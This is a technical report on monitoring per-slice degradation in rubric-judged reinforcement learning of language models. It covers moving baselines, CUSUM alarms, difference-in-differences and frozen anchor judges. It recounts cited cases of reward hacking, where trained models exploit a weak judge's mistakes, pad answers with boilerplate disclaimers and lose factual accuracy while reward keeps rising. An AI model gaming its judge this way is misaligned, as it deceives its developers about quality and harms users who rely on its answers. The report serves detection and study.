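# Relative baselines for telling slice degradation from expected learning progress

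## Why a fixed baseline misreads a model that is still learning

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers to a batch of prompts, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward answers more likely. A program can often check answers in arithmetic or programming. Medical advice and explanations of a research field can't be checked this way, so developers commonly have a second language model, the judge, grade them. The reward should rise during training, which makes it hard to notice when the model gets worse at one part of its work while improving overall.

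A small training run from August 2026 shows the difficulty. In *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents*, Tam, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write software tools. Each tool consists of a Python function and a schema, a structured description of the function's name and parameters that lets a model call it. In an early configuration, the mean reward for writing tools rose from 1.363 at step 1 to 2.123 at step 5, then fell to 1.641 at step 6 and 1.402 at step 7. The model had started writing code with several helper functions, and its schemas now often named a function that the code did not contain. Between steps 5 and 6, the share of outputs failing the first structural check rose from 2.6% to 23.9%, and each failure scored zero on the test questions. Tools that passed the check answered an average of 5.26 of 8 test questions,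 down only slightly from 5.44 a step earlier.

An engineer who compared every step with step 1 would have seen no fault at step 6, even though structural failures had just risen ninefold, because all six logged quantities (three rewards and three failure rates) were still better than at the start. At step 7, three of the six were worse than at the start, but the main reward was not. Tam and colleagues recommend logging each kind of structural failure separately and suggest an alert when more than 10% of outputs fail the first check. That alert would have fired at step 6, but also at steps 1 and 2, when the failure rate was 34.9% and 10.4% and falling fast. The separate rates gave no advance warning either, since mismatched function names were at 0.0% at step 5. Separate logging helps locate a fault, but it doesn't establish what value each number should be compared with.

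Judges often grade from a rubric, which *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) defines as a structured set of evaluation criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical version. Each prompt has its own list of weighted criteria, the judge decides whether the answer meets each one, and the reward is the share of the total weight that belongs to the criteria met, from 0 to 1. If a medical question has criteria for the right drug (weight 5), the right dose (weight 3) and a warning about side effects (weight 2), an answer with the right drug and the warning but not the right dose earns 0.7.

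During training, engineers save and score copies of the model, called checkpoints, at regular intervals. Mahmoud and colleagues did so every 25 training iterations, on a fixed set of 300 prompts per domain. A slice is a part of the training or evaluation tasks whose reward engineers track separately, such as one medical specialty, one type of prompt or one kind of rubric criterion. The aggregate reward is the weighted mean over all slices. If the reward on a slice with 5% of the weight falls by 0.10, the aggregate falls by only 0.005, and gains in other slices between two checkpoints may more than offset that.

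Slices also learn at different speeds. *Autorubric* (2026), which presents a rubric-grading framework, describes a run in which criteria for style, phrasing and format improved most, while some criteria for content and facts stayed unresolved. Degradation can be just as uneven. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) ran a preliminary set of questions on seven dimensions of model behavior. Self-interest and acceptance of human oversight shifted most clearly, while the overall score did not change.

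The simplest way to monitor a slice is to record its score at one early checkpoint and compare all later scores with it. This fixed baseline is unrelated to the "baseline" in policy-gradient methods, which the training algorithm subtracts from rewards to reduce the variance of its updates. Fixed baselines suit quantities that should stay the same, but a model's scores should change a lot during training. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model whose rubric score on science questions rose from 0.232 to 0.643. If a slice that had improved this much then lost 0.08, it would still be 0.33 above its baseline.

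### What a slice's reward contains

It helps to write the judged reward of a slice at training step t as a sum:

R(t) = R(0) + C(t) + P(t) + J(t) + D(t) + e(t)

R(0) is the score at the start. C is common progress, the improvement that normal training would bring to all slices alike, for instance from learning to follow instructions and finish answers. P is progress specific to this slice, positive if the model improves faster on it than on the rest and negative if it improves more slowly. J is the change in the judge's error since the start. D is real degradation, which is zero in a healthy slice and negative otherwise, and e is sampling noise.

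R(0), C and P together make up the expected trajectory, the course the slice would take if training were going normally. "Degradation" can therefore mean either that a slice's true quality falls below an earlier level or that it keeps rising but stays clearly below its expected trajectory. D is negative in both cases, but quality falls below its starting level only when D outweighs C and P combined.

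The judge term needs the most care because training affects it. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that as the training reward rises, the model both improves and learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. If the judge's score rises by more than the quality of the outputs, J is positive, which is called judge inflation. A positive J can completely hide a negative D. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a similar case in a search agent. The agent's reward, which came from a program rather than a judge, held steady at 0.50 while the share of questions it answered exactly right fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

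A judge that is always wrong in the same way does less harm. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *Rubric Dropout* that a fixed bias only shifts a judge's whole curve by a constant. In the sum above, that constant is part of R(0), so it cancels in any comparison over time. Kaplan makes the same argument for before-and-after tests, but adds that the judge will still miss a change that falls entirely within its blind spots.

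R combines all of these effects into one number per checkpoint. A gain of 0.02 on a slice could mean slow, healthy progress, a larger gain that has since been mostly lost, or a decline hidden by a judge that now scores more leniently. R alone can't distinguish these cases, so the engineer needs additional information.

### Three moving references

A fixed baseline subtracts R(0) and leaves the other five terms mixed together. A moving reference is a comparison value that changes during training, so subtracting it also removes the expected improvement. The residual is the slice's observed reward minus this reference. There are three kinds of moving reference, each based on a different source of information.

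The aggregate trend baseline uses the other slices as well. Its reference is the slice's starting score plus the rise in aggregate reward since then. Subtracting this reference from the slice's current score cancels any progress, judge inflation or degradation that all slices share. The residual keeps the slice's own progress (P), judge inflation (J) and degradation (D) to the extent that they differ from the average over all slices.

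A frozen anchor judge is a second judge that grades the same outputs as the training judge but is never updated and does not contribute to the reward. Progress affects both judges' scores, whether it is common across slices or specific to one, and so does real degradation if both judges can detect it. The difference between the scores is therefore mostly judge inflation, J, plus any error the frozen judge has developed as the model's answers changed. A slice can get much worse without widening this difference.

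A forecast estimates the slice's expected trajectory from its own early curve or from the curves of comparable runs, and that estimate serves as the reference. If the estimate is right, C and P cancel, and J, D and noise remain. This is the only one of the three that is meant to remove a slice's particular progress while leaving its degradation in place. It also depends most on a guess, and if the forecast is repeatedly refitted to recent scores, the drift can become part of the expected trajectory.

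A reference can fail by leaving expected improvement in the residual or by removing the drift that the residual should reveal. In the first case, a fast learner's gains can hide a real loss, while a slow learner can look damaged when nothing is wrong with it. In the second case, called absorption, the residual shrinks because the reference has moved along with the drift. Guarding against one fault tends to invite the other, because a reference that follows healthy learning closely may also follow decay. No known study has compared all three references on the same slices, so how they compare is inferred from cases that each tried one or two of them.

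### Five situations

In the running example, one slice and the aggregate both start at 0.50, and both judges agree at that point. The table gives the scores at a later checkpoint in five situations, with no noise and an accurate frozen judge.

| Situation | Slice, training judge | Slice, frozen judge | Aggregate | Expected slice score | Slice against fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: healthy slice | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | +0.10 |
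| B: degraded slice | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.60 | +0.02 |
| C: judge inflation | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| D: whole run lags | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.60 | +0.02 |
| E: slow but healthy slice | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.52 | +0.02 |

In all five cases, normal training would bring common progress of 0.10. Nothing else changes in A. In B the slice has degraded by 0.08, and in D every slice has degraded by that amount. In C a real loss of 0.12 and judge inflation of 0.12 cancel exactly in the training judge's score. In E the 0.08 shortfall comes from particular progress. For example, the slice might consist of long proofs, which the model was always going to learn late.

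The last column is always positive, so a fixed baseline shows improvement in all five situations. In C, the slice's true quality has fallen below its starting level, but the baseline still shows +0.10, the same as for the healthy slice. Quality in B and D has risen a little, so they are degraded only in the sense that they lag behind expectation.

The rows for B and E have the same scores, from both judges and in the aggregate, and differ only in the expected score. An engineer cannot determine from any analysis of those scores whether to roll the model back or leave it alone. That decision also requires some idea of how fast the model should be learning this slice.

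### Noise, false alarms and delay

Real scores are noisy, and slices are noisier than aggregates because they contain fewer prompts. If a slice has 200 prompts whose individual rewards have a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error of its mean (the typical distance between the measured mean and the true one) is 0.4 divided by the square root of 200, or about 0.028. The difference between two such independent means has a standard error larger by a factor of the square root of 2, or about 0.04. The 0.02 gain in situation B is therefore half a standard error, too small to distinguish from no change. The shortfall of 0.08 is two standard errors, enough to raise suspicion. With twenty equally weighted slices of this size, the aggregate averages 4,000 prompts and has a standard error of about 0.006, so its curve looks smooth even though the slice scores fluctuate.

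Scores on smaller slices can be misleading. A checkpoint of Verma's scored 66.7% on a trivia benchmark when tested on about 36 questions, but 55.6% when tested on 500.

The noise can be reduced with little extra effort. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the noise that comes from which questions happen to be in the test from the noise that comes from a model answering the same question differently each time. Using the same prompts at every checkpoint removes much of the first kind from a comparison, because hard prompts stay hard. If a prompt's scores at two checkpoints have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference in the example drops from 0.04 back to 0.028. Averaging repeated answers reduces the second kind. When Wang compared two training runs on 500 software tasks, averaging each run over five successive checkpoints raised the strength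 of the evidence from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5. In monitoring, this averaging can delay detection, because the average still contains four old checkpoints when a slice begins to fail.

Any alarm rule trades false alarms against detection delay, the time between the start of a drift and the alarm. Suppose an engineer raises an alarm whenever a slice's residual falls more than two standard errors below zero, here −0.08. With normally distributed noise, a healthy slice crosses that line in about 2.3% of checks. Twenty slices over thirty checkpoints make 600 checks and about 14 false alarms, enough for a team to start ignoring them. Moving the line to three standard errors, or −0.12, leaves about one false alarm in the whole run, but a slice with a true shortfall of 0.08 will then cross the line in only about one check in six. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement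 Learning* (2026), which concerns teams of learning agents and not language models, says the key limitation of monitoring by reward is that noise makes detectors less stable and delays the discovery of real shifts.

Four mildly bad readings in a row are stronger evidence of a decline than one, but judging each check on its own ignores this. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds the readings up. To detect a decline, it divides each residual by its standard error and reverses the sign, so that bad readings are positive. It then subtracts a small allowance k, adds the result to a running total, and resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative. It signals an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold h. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on industrial quality control, recommends setting k to half the size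 of the shift one wants to catch quickly, measured in standard errors, and uses k = 0.5 and h = 5.

Suppose a slice with a true shortfall of 0.08 produces residuals of −0.05, −0.11, −0.06 and −0.10 at four successive checkpoints. Dividing these by the standard error of 0.04 and reversing the sign gives 1.25, 2.75, 1.5 and 2.5. After subtracting 0.5 from each, the running total is 0.75, 3.0, 4.0 and then 6.0, which triggers the alarm at the fourth check even though no single residual reached the three-standard-error line at −0.12.

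The chapter's table of average waiting times shows that this is no lucky draw. For a CUSUM with these settings, watching for shifts in both directions, and for an alarm on any single reading more than three standard errors from zero, the averages are:

| True shift | In the example | CUSUM, checks until alarm | Single-reading rule, checks until alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 465 | 370 |
| 1 standard error | 0.04 | 10.4 | 43.9 |
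| 2 standard errors | 0.08 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| 3 standard errors | 0.12 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

The CUSUM detects small, lasting shifts much faster and large ones slightly more slowly. With a checkpoint every 25 iterations, it would take about 100 iterations to detect a drop of 0.08 and about 260 to detect a drop of 0.04. Across twenty slices, it would still raise a false alarm about once every 23 checkpoints. Other tests keep the total risk of a false alarm below a chosen limit, however often an engineer checks.

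These waiting times assume that a healthy slice's residuals scatter independently around zero. A poor reference breaks that assumption, and no choice of h can fix it. If every residual uses the same noisy score from one early checkpoint, for example, that score's error enters every check with the same sign, and the CUSUM adds it up as if it were drift. Progress left in the residuals causes more serious errors. Against the fixed baseline, the degraded slice in situation B has a residual of +0.02. The running total for declines therefore stays near zero, apart from brief excursions due to noise, and more checkpoints at that level will not bring it closer to a reliable alarm. If an engineer uses the aggregate trend for situation E instead, the residual is −0.08 at every check like the one in the table, and the CUSUM will raise an alarm after about four of them even though the slice is learning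 as expected.

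## Subtracting the aggregate trend: a medical training run where one kind of criterion fell

The aggregate trend takes the least extra work of the three references, because the training log already contains the scores it needs. Mahmoud and colleagues provide an example, although they weren't studying how to monitor slices. In their rubric experiments, they scored each kind of criterion separately at the start and end of a run, and scores on one kind fell while the average rose.

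### Four runs and a panel of judges

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, four times. Two runs used 12,519 medical prompts and two used 19,806 science prompts. In each domain, one run had a weak training judge (GPT-4o-mini) and the other a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B), and all other settings were identical. A reference panel of three stronger judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), used only for evaluation, graded the same answers from the same rubrics. On medical answers from the untrained model, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of criteria and the strong judge on 92.1%.

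To see how much of the rising reward came from the judge's mistakes, the researchers looked only at new credits, which are criteria that the training judge marked as met at one checkpoint but not at the one before. The exploitation rate is the share of these credits, by rubric weight, that all three panel judges reject. Under the weak judge, it rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. These are low estimates, since a credit counts as valid if even one panel judge accepts it.

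An outside test, HealthBench, confirmed the damage. It uses medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. With the weak judge, the model's HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this as losing 25% of the gain, though their scores give 19%. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still 0.316 at step 450. The weak judge's reward kept rising until the end of training or close to it, so an aggregate trend built from that reward would have risen while quality fell. Any slice that rose with the trend would have had a residual near zero.

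The researchers also tried a warning sign that needs no second judge, the self-internalization gap. The model writes ten answers to each prompt with the rubric included in its instructions. The gap is the average log-probability per token that the model assigns to those answers without the rubric, minus the same average with it. It is normally negative and approaches zero as the model becomes more likely to write such answers without seeing the rubric. Within each run, its correlation with the panel's reward was 0.91 to 0.97, and it peaked within 100 steps of when the reward did. The gap can suggest when to stop a run, but it can't single out one kind of criterion, at least in this form, because the instructions contain the whole rubric at once.

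### One kind of criterion against the rest

A language model sorted 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts into kinds, based on what the judge has to check. Presence-based criteria reward an answer for containing something, such as three symptoms of a disease. Absence-based criteria require an answer to be free of something, such as medical errors or invented eligibility rules. Presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight, and the share that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%. Absence-based criteria carried 8.6% of the weight, and the share that the answers met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

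The absence-based slice lost 2.0 points against a fixed baseline. The weighted mean of the two kinds of criteria rose by 13.4 points, so the slice's residual against the aggregate trend is −15.4. (The published total, which includes the 1.1% of criteria that fitted neither kind, rose by 13.5.) The presence-based criteria alone gained 14.9 points, so the slice's residual against them is −16.9.

Mahmoud and colleagues do not name the run behind these figures, but answer length shows which one it was. In the same analysis, answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, a factor of 2.8, which matches the growth they report for the medical run with the strong judge. The factor for the weak-judge run was 4.1. The slice therefore fell in the healthier of the two medical runs.

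The figures have no error bars, and each configuration had only one training run, so the noise can only be estimated roughly. If weight is spread evenly, this slice has 8.6% of the criteria, or about 1,100. With half of them met, the standard error of the share is 1.5 points, and that of a change between two checkpoints is 1.5 to 2.1 points, depending on how strongly their results correlate. The true error is probably larger, because several criteria grade the same answer. Noise could therefore explain the fall of 2.0 points, but the shortfall of 15.4 points is about seven standard errors. Almost all of that shortfall comes from assuming that this slice should have improved as much as the others.

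### How a slice shrinks its own residual

The residuals of −15.4 and −16.9 differ because the aggregate includes the slice under test. Let w be the slice's share of the weight, s its change since the start and o the average change of everything else. The aggregate then changes by ws + (1 − w)o, and subtracting this from s gives

residual = s − ws − (1 − w)o = (1 − w)(s − o)

The residual therefore shows only a fraction 1 − w of the slice's difference from the rest, where w is the slice's share of the total weight. Absence-based criteria have 8.7% of the combined weight of the two kinds, so their difference of −16.9 becomes a residual of 0.913 × −16.9 = −15.4. The reduction is slight for a small slice, but for a slice with half the weight, the residual shows only half the difference.

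The usual remedy is a leave-one-out mean, which averages all slices except the one under test, so the residual is s − o. If the weights are constant, this multiplies the residual and its noise by the same factor, so an alarm set in standard errors fires at the same checkpoint with either mean. Leaving the slice out matters when an engineer uses one threshold in points for all slices or wants to know which shortfall is largest.

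A finer breakdown of the same run shows both effects. The last two columns follow from the published changes and the total rise of 13.5 points.

| Kind of criterion | Share of weight | Change, points | Minus aggregate | Minus all others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | +23.4 | +9.9 | +10.2 |
| Lists required items | 17.9% | +18.1 | +4.6 | +5.6 |
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | +12.5 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
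| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | +34.9 | +21.4 | +23.4 |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | +5.7 | −7.8 | −8.8 |
| Verified correctness (absence-based) | 3.6% | +2.9 | −10.6 | −11.0 |
| Constraints (absence-based) | 5.0% | −6.3 | −19.8 | −20.8 |

Specific facts make up nearly half the weight, so their shortfall doubles when the reference excludes them. Style criteria improved by 5.7 points but still look far behind, partly because safety disclaimers gained so much. Disclaimers carry 8.4% of the weight but supplied 2.9 points of the aggregate's rise, and everything else rose by only 11.5 points on average. As Mahmoud and colleagues point out, a model can satisfy such criteria by appending boilerplate. Because the weighted residuals must sum to zero, these easy gains in one slice lower the residuals of all the others.

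A median over slices resists this kind of distortion. The median change in the table is 12.5 points, and it would be the same if disclaimers had gained 70. But a median counts a slice with 3% of the weight as much as one with 49%, although small slices are noisier. It also starts to reflect the degradation once about half the slices are affected.

Scores on individual problems can change even more unevenly than scores on kinds of criteria. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026), which compares methods for training on several domains, includes results for one model trained only on mathematics and another trained on five domains. On 30 competition problems with 64 attempts each, the five-domain model averaged 73.4% and the mathematics model 70.4%. The paper's text gives the five-domain model 16 wins, 11 losses and 3 ties, but the printed results show 12, 9 and 9. The differences ranged from +50 points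 to −23. Gains of 41, 49 and 50 points on three problems account for more than the whole advantage. On the other 27, the five-domain model was 1.6 points worse on average, and the median difference over all 30 was zero. The comparison shows how unevenly results can differ across problems even when the average is good, but it doesn't show drift over time, because these are two finished models and not two checkpoints of one run.

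### Parallel trends

The leave-one-out residual has the same form as difference-in-differences, a method that economists and health researchers use to estimate the effects of policies. Sutton, Francetic and colleagues (2026) explain the simplest version in *Guide to recent advances in difference-in-differences methodology for population health studies*. Researchers take the change over time in a group exposed to a policy and subtract the change in an unexposed group. The result is an unbiased estimate of the policy's effect if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the policy, which is called the parallel trends assumption. In a training run, this assumption means that a healthy slice gains as many points as the rest, so its particular progress, P, is zero.

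Sutton and colleagues warn that the parallel trends assumption is harder to justify over long periods. The method also assumes that the policy does not affect the unexposed group, a condition known as no spillovers. Slices of one model can hardly meet this condition because they share weights, so training on one can help or harm another.

Differences in difficulty and prior knowledge can break the assumption even when nothing is wrong. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on one domain at a time and tested it on four. After training on mathematics, its accuracy rose by 25.7 points in mathematics, 9.0 in science, 9.0 in logic and 3.8 on puzzles. The unweighted average gain is 11.9 points, so subtracting it gives puzzles a residual of −8.1 even though puzzle accuracy improved. When they trained the model on puzzles instead, puzzle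 accuracy rose by 26.7 points. The size of a normal gain therefore depends on both the slice and the training data.

Ceilings cause a similar problem. To match the presence-based criteria's gain of 14.9 points, a slice that started at 95% would have to reach 109.9%. One alternative is to assume parallel trends in log-odds, the logarithm of the share of criteria met divided by the share not met. On that scale the presence-based criteria rose by 0.66, and the same rise takes a slice from 95% to 97.4%. A healthy slice that started at 95% would then gain 2.4 points, which plain subtraction would wrongly show as a shortfall of 12.5 points. *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* (2024) says that choosing between probabilities and log-odds is often the main choice in practice, and derives the bias from picking the wrong scale. The choice matters little for the absence-based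 criteria because they started near 50%. Their residual against the presence-based criteria is −16.9 points by plain subtraction and −17.8 points if the expected value comes from log-odds.

The same question arises for scores of whole answers. Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, prove that trends stay parallel under every increasing transformation of the individual outcomes only if, essentially, one part of the population is as good as randomly divided between the groups and the rest has stable outcomes over time. Slices chosen by subject or difficulty will rarely meet this condition, so an engineer who assumes parallel trends must also justify the chosen scale.

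Changes in the prompt mix are easier to prevent. Suppose half the prompts in a slice are easy and score 0.8, and the other half are hard and score 0.4, for an average of 0.60. If only a quarter of the prompts in later batches are easy, the average falls to 0.50 without any change in the model. Sant'Anna and Xu (2023), in *Difference-in-Differences with Compositional Changes*, derive the bias from ignoring such shifts and the loss of precision from allowing for shifts that did not happen. A fixed set of evaluation prompts avoids the problem, but training batches may not be comparable from one step to the next.

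Difficulty can also mislead when the prompts stay fixed. When Mahmoud and colleagues pooled all prompts and checkpoints, answers that met more criteria did not seem to contain more false claims, because hard prompts produced both low scores and many errors. After they subtracted each prompt's average, they found a weak positive correlation (0.18), meaning that as the model met more criteria on a given prompt, it also tended to make more false claims.

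### A falling slice or one that was not learning

A slice-specific slope relaxes the parallel trends assumption. The engineer multiplies the change in the other slices by a number β before subtracting it, where β is how many points this slice normally gains for each point the others gain. For the absence-based criteria, the residual becomes

−2.0 − 14.9β

With β = 1, this equals the leave-one-out residual of −16.9. With β = 0, which means these criteria normally gain nothing from this kind of training, it equals the fixed-baseline change of −2.0. Using the larger standard error from above, 2.1 points, the shortfall reaches two standard errors once β exceeds about 0.15. The verdict therefore depends on whether healthy absence-based criteria would gain at least a seventh as fast as the others, and the start and end scores of one run aren't enough to determine that. A low slope is plausible,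 since these criteria accounted for only 8.6% of the reward.

The −15.4 points alone show only that this slice gained much less from training than the rest, which isn't enough to establish degradation. Within the slice, constraints fell by 6.3 points, about two to three standard errors by the same rough method, while verified correctness rose by 2.9. The same checkpoints show a similar split on HealthBench's physician-written rubrics, where constraints fell by 4.5 points and verified correctness rose by 4.7. The overall absence-based score stayed flat there. Constraints are therefore a good candidate for a real decline. Verified correctness improved, so it would count as degraded only if a larger gain had been expected.

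Intermediate scores would help, because a slice that improves and then declines has a different curve from one that never improved. In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026) trained a model on code, mathematics, question answering and creative writing, in that order. Its mathematics score was 59.6 after the code stage, 66.5 after the mathematics stage and 57.7 at the end. The final score was only 2.0 points lower than after the code stage, the same change as for the absence-based criteria, but 8.8 points lower than after the mathematics stage. The mean over the four domains fell by only 0.5 between the mathematics stage and the end. The loss in mathematics is clear because the model had recently scored higher, and a short refresher on mathematics brought the score back to 66.0.

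For monitoring, β has to come from data without the suspected drift, such as earlier checkpoints or comparable healthy runs. Fitting β to the whole run treats the drift as normal behavior. Early checkpoints can also give a poor estimate, because the other slices may have moved so little that noise dominates, and a slope that was right early on can be wrong once scores approach a ceiling.

### The residual in situations A to E

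In the running example, the slice and the aggregate both start at 0.50, so the plain residual is the slice's current score minus the aggregate's. The third column multiplies the aggregate's rise by the correct slope before subtracting it from the slice's change. The slope is 1 in situations A to D and 0.2 in E, where healthy learning raises the slice by 0.02 while the aggregate rises by 0.10.

| Situation | Plain residual | Residual with correct slope | Result of the plain residual |
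|---|---|---|---|
| A: healthy slice | 0.00 | 0.00 | correctly no alarm |
| B: degraded slice | −0.08 | −0.08 | correct alarm |
| C: judge inflation | 0.00 | 0.00 | missed |
| D: whole run lags | 0.00 | 0.00 | missed |
| E: slow but healthy slice | −0.08 | 0.00 | false alarm |

The plain residual catches B, which the fixed baseline missed, and the correct slope removes the false alarm in E. If the engineer instead fits the slope to the scores in the table, B also gets a slope of 0.2, and its residual disappears along with E's.

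Changing the slope doesn't help with D, where all slices share the loss, or with C, where judge inflation hides it. Uneven inflation can also make an accurately scored slice look degraded. In the four runs of Mahmoud and colleagues, the most common error was crediting a criterion with two requirements when the answer met only one, which accounted for 32.9% of the wrong credits. Slices with many such criteria could raise the aggregate and make a slice with simpler criteria appear to lag.

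### What the rubric leaves out

A judge from outside the training run could help with situation C, but Mahmoud and colleagues found that its instructions matter as much as its independence. In the medical run with the strong training judge, they had the three panel judges compare the trained model's answers with the base model's. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4% without it.

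Their ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, explain the reversal. Completeness rose from 4.56 to 5.63, but factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00, relevance from 5.91 to 4.82 and conciseness from 5.71 to 2.80. The rubrics rewarded coverage far more directly than they penalized padding or errors, so the loss of conciseness barely affected the rubric scores. Neither reweighting the slices nor using a second judge with the same rubric would have revealed it.

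## Comparing with a frozen judge: rubric training runs scored by two judges

A frozen judge can show when the training judge has begun to credit answers for criteria they don't meet, but it can't reveal what their shared rubric leaves out. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang and colleagues used a frozen second judge to track entire training runs.

### Two judges, one set of answers

The training runs used Qwen3 models with 8, 4 and 1.7 billion parameters, with medical prompts in some runs and science prompts in others. GPT-4o-mini was the training judge. Every 20 steps, the model answered benchmark questions that weren't in its training data, and both GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded each answer. The medical models answered 1,000 prompts from HealthBench-Hard, a difficult subset of HealthBench. The science scores cover 368 prompts from ResearchQA, a set of research questions from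 75 fields.

The researchers mainly wanted to test dropout, a remedy that leaves a random part of each rubric out of the reward at every step. Their base runs, without dropout, show the problem.

In the medical base run with the largest model, both judges' scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's kept climbing to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points. On ResearchQA, the stronger judge's score fell much further, from a peak of 67.5% near step 200 to about 46% at step 600. Between steps 400 and 600, the reward on the training prompts averaged 98.0% in the medical run and 94.8% in the science run.

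Science fell by more than 21 points, which is far too much to be noise. The medical decline is only about 3 points, and part of that may be noise because the highest of 30 noisy readings tends to lie above the true curve. The 15-point widening of the medical gap is harder to explain as noise.

### Where the comparison comes from

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced this kind of test in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used reward models, which output a single number for an answer and do not grade it against a rubric. A fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of human raters and labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on these labels, optimized a language model against each proxy and scored the results with both. As optimization went on, the gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement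 learning, they fitted it with

gold score = d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's outputs have moved from those of the initial model, and α and β are fitted constants. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = exp(α/β − 1). Larger proxies had a smaller β and about the same α, so the model could move further before the gold score turned down.

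Researchers still use this design. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and asked how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. The useful KL divergence grows only logarithmically with the number of comparisons, so going from a thousand to a million comparisons roughly doubles it.

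In these experiments the gold model defines quality, so it can't be wrong. Gao and colleagues point out that their setup therefore misses any mismatch between the labels and what people want. The 2026 rubric runs are closer to real monitoring. Yang and colleagues used two ready-made judges from different developers, neither of which defines quality, and tested the models on new questions. They also recorded verdicts on single criteria, so the gap can be broken down by criterion.

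### The criteria behind the gap

At step 600, the training judge accepted 87.7% of the medical criteria and the stronger judge accepted 48.7%, a gap of 39.0 points. (These shares count every criterion with positive weight equally, so they differ from the benchmark scores.) Only the training judge gave credit on 41.5% of the criteria, and only the stronger judge did on 2.5%. The gap is the difference between these two figures. In science, the corresponding figures were 43.4% and 0.1%. The error was almost entirely excess credit, so very little canceled out in the gap. If a judge gave too much credit on some criteria and too little on others, the gap could be near zero while both errors grew.

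The stronger judge's verdicts also differ by type of criterion. The table compares the 8-billion-parameter base runs with runs that dropped about half of each rubric.

| Type of criterion | Accepted by stronger judge, base | With 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Medical: clinical content | 50.2% | 54.1% |
| Medical: awareness of context (part of clinical) | 31.3% | 44.0% |
| Medical: communication | 35.4% | 35.9% |
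| Science: comparisons | 41.9% | 55.9% |
| Science: limitations | 52.4% | 64.8% |
| Science: impact | 48.9% | 58.0% |
| Science: examples | 59.5% | 63.4% |
| Science: other | 50.9% | 55.5% |
| Science: citations | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Scores from one checkpoint can't show that a slice has fallen. Citations have by far the lowest score, but it is equally low in both runs, so the models probably never learned to meet those criteria. The dropout runs are a useful comparison because they reached similar peaks to the base runs and declined less afterward. Comparisons, limitations and awareness of context differ most between the runs, so they are the most likely to have declined. Scores by type from around the peak would show which types actually fell.

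The training judge's scores showed little of this. The training judge accepted 89.5% of the science criteria in the base run and 88.3% with dropout, while the stronger judge accepted 46.0% and 53.4%, respectively.

### Difference, ratio and log ratio

An engineer can compare the two scores by subtracting the frozen judge's score from the training judge's or by dividing one by the other. Each method assumes a particular kind of error in the training judge. For example, a slice's true quality might rise from 0.30 to 0.60 while the frozen judge measures it correctly and the training judge has a fixed fault throughout.

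| Fixed fault of the training judge | Its score | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 0.10 to every score | 0.40 → 0.70 | 0.10 → 0.10 | 1.33 → 1.17 |
| Scores 20% too high | 0.36 → 0.72 | 0.06 → 0.12 | 1.20 → 1.20 |
| Credits half of all unmet criteria | 0.65 → 0.80 | 0.35 → 0.20 | 2.17 → 1.33 |

The difference cancels a constant bias, and the ratio cancels a proportional one. Choosing the wrong one makes ordinary learning look like a change in the judge. In the second row, for example, the difference doubles even though the judge is exactly as generous as before.

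The log ratio is the natural logarithm of the ratio, or log T − log F, where T is the training judge's score and F is the frozen judge's. Unlike the ratio, it counts inflation and deflation of the same proportion equally. For example, ratios of 1.25 and 0.80 become +0.22 and −0.22. Successive changes in the log ratio also add up, which suits a running sum such as the CUSUM.

Neither form of the ratio works well near zero, and taking logarithms doesn't help. If a slice has 200 independent criteria and the frozen judge accepts 4% of them, the standard error is about 1.4 points. If the training judge accepts 8%, the ratio is 2, but shifting the frozen judge's score by one standard error changes the ratio to about 1.5 or 3.1. For the citation criteria in the science runs, the stronger judge accepted 0.5% in the base run and 0.0% with 30% dropout, so the ratio is undefined for the dropout run.

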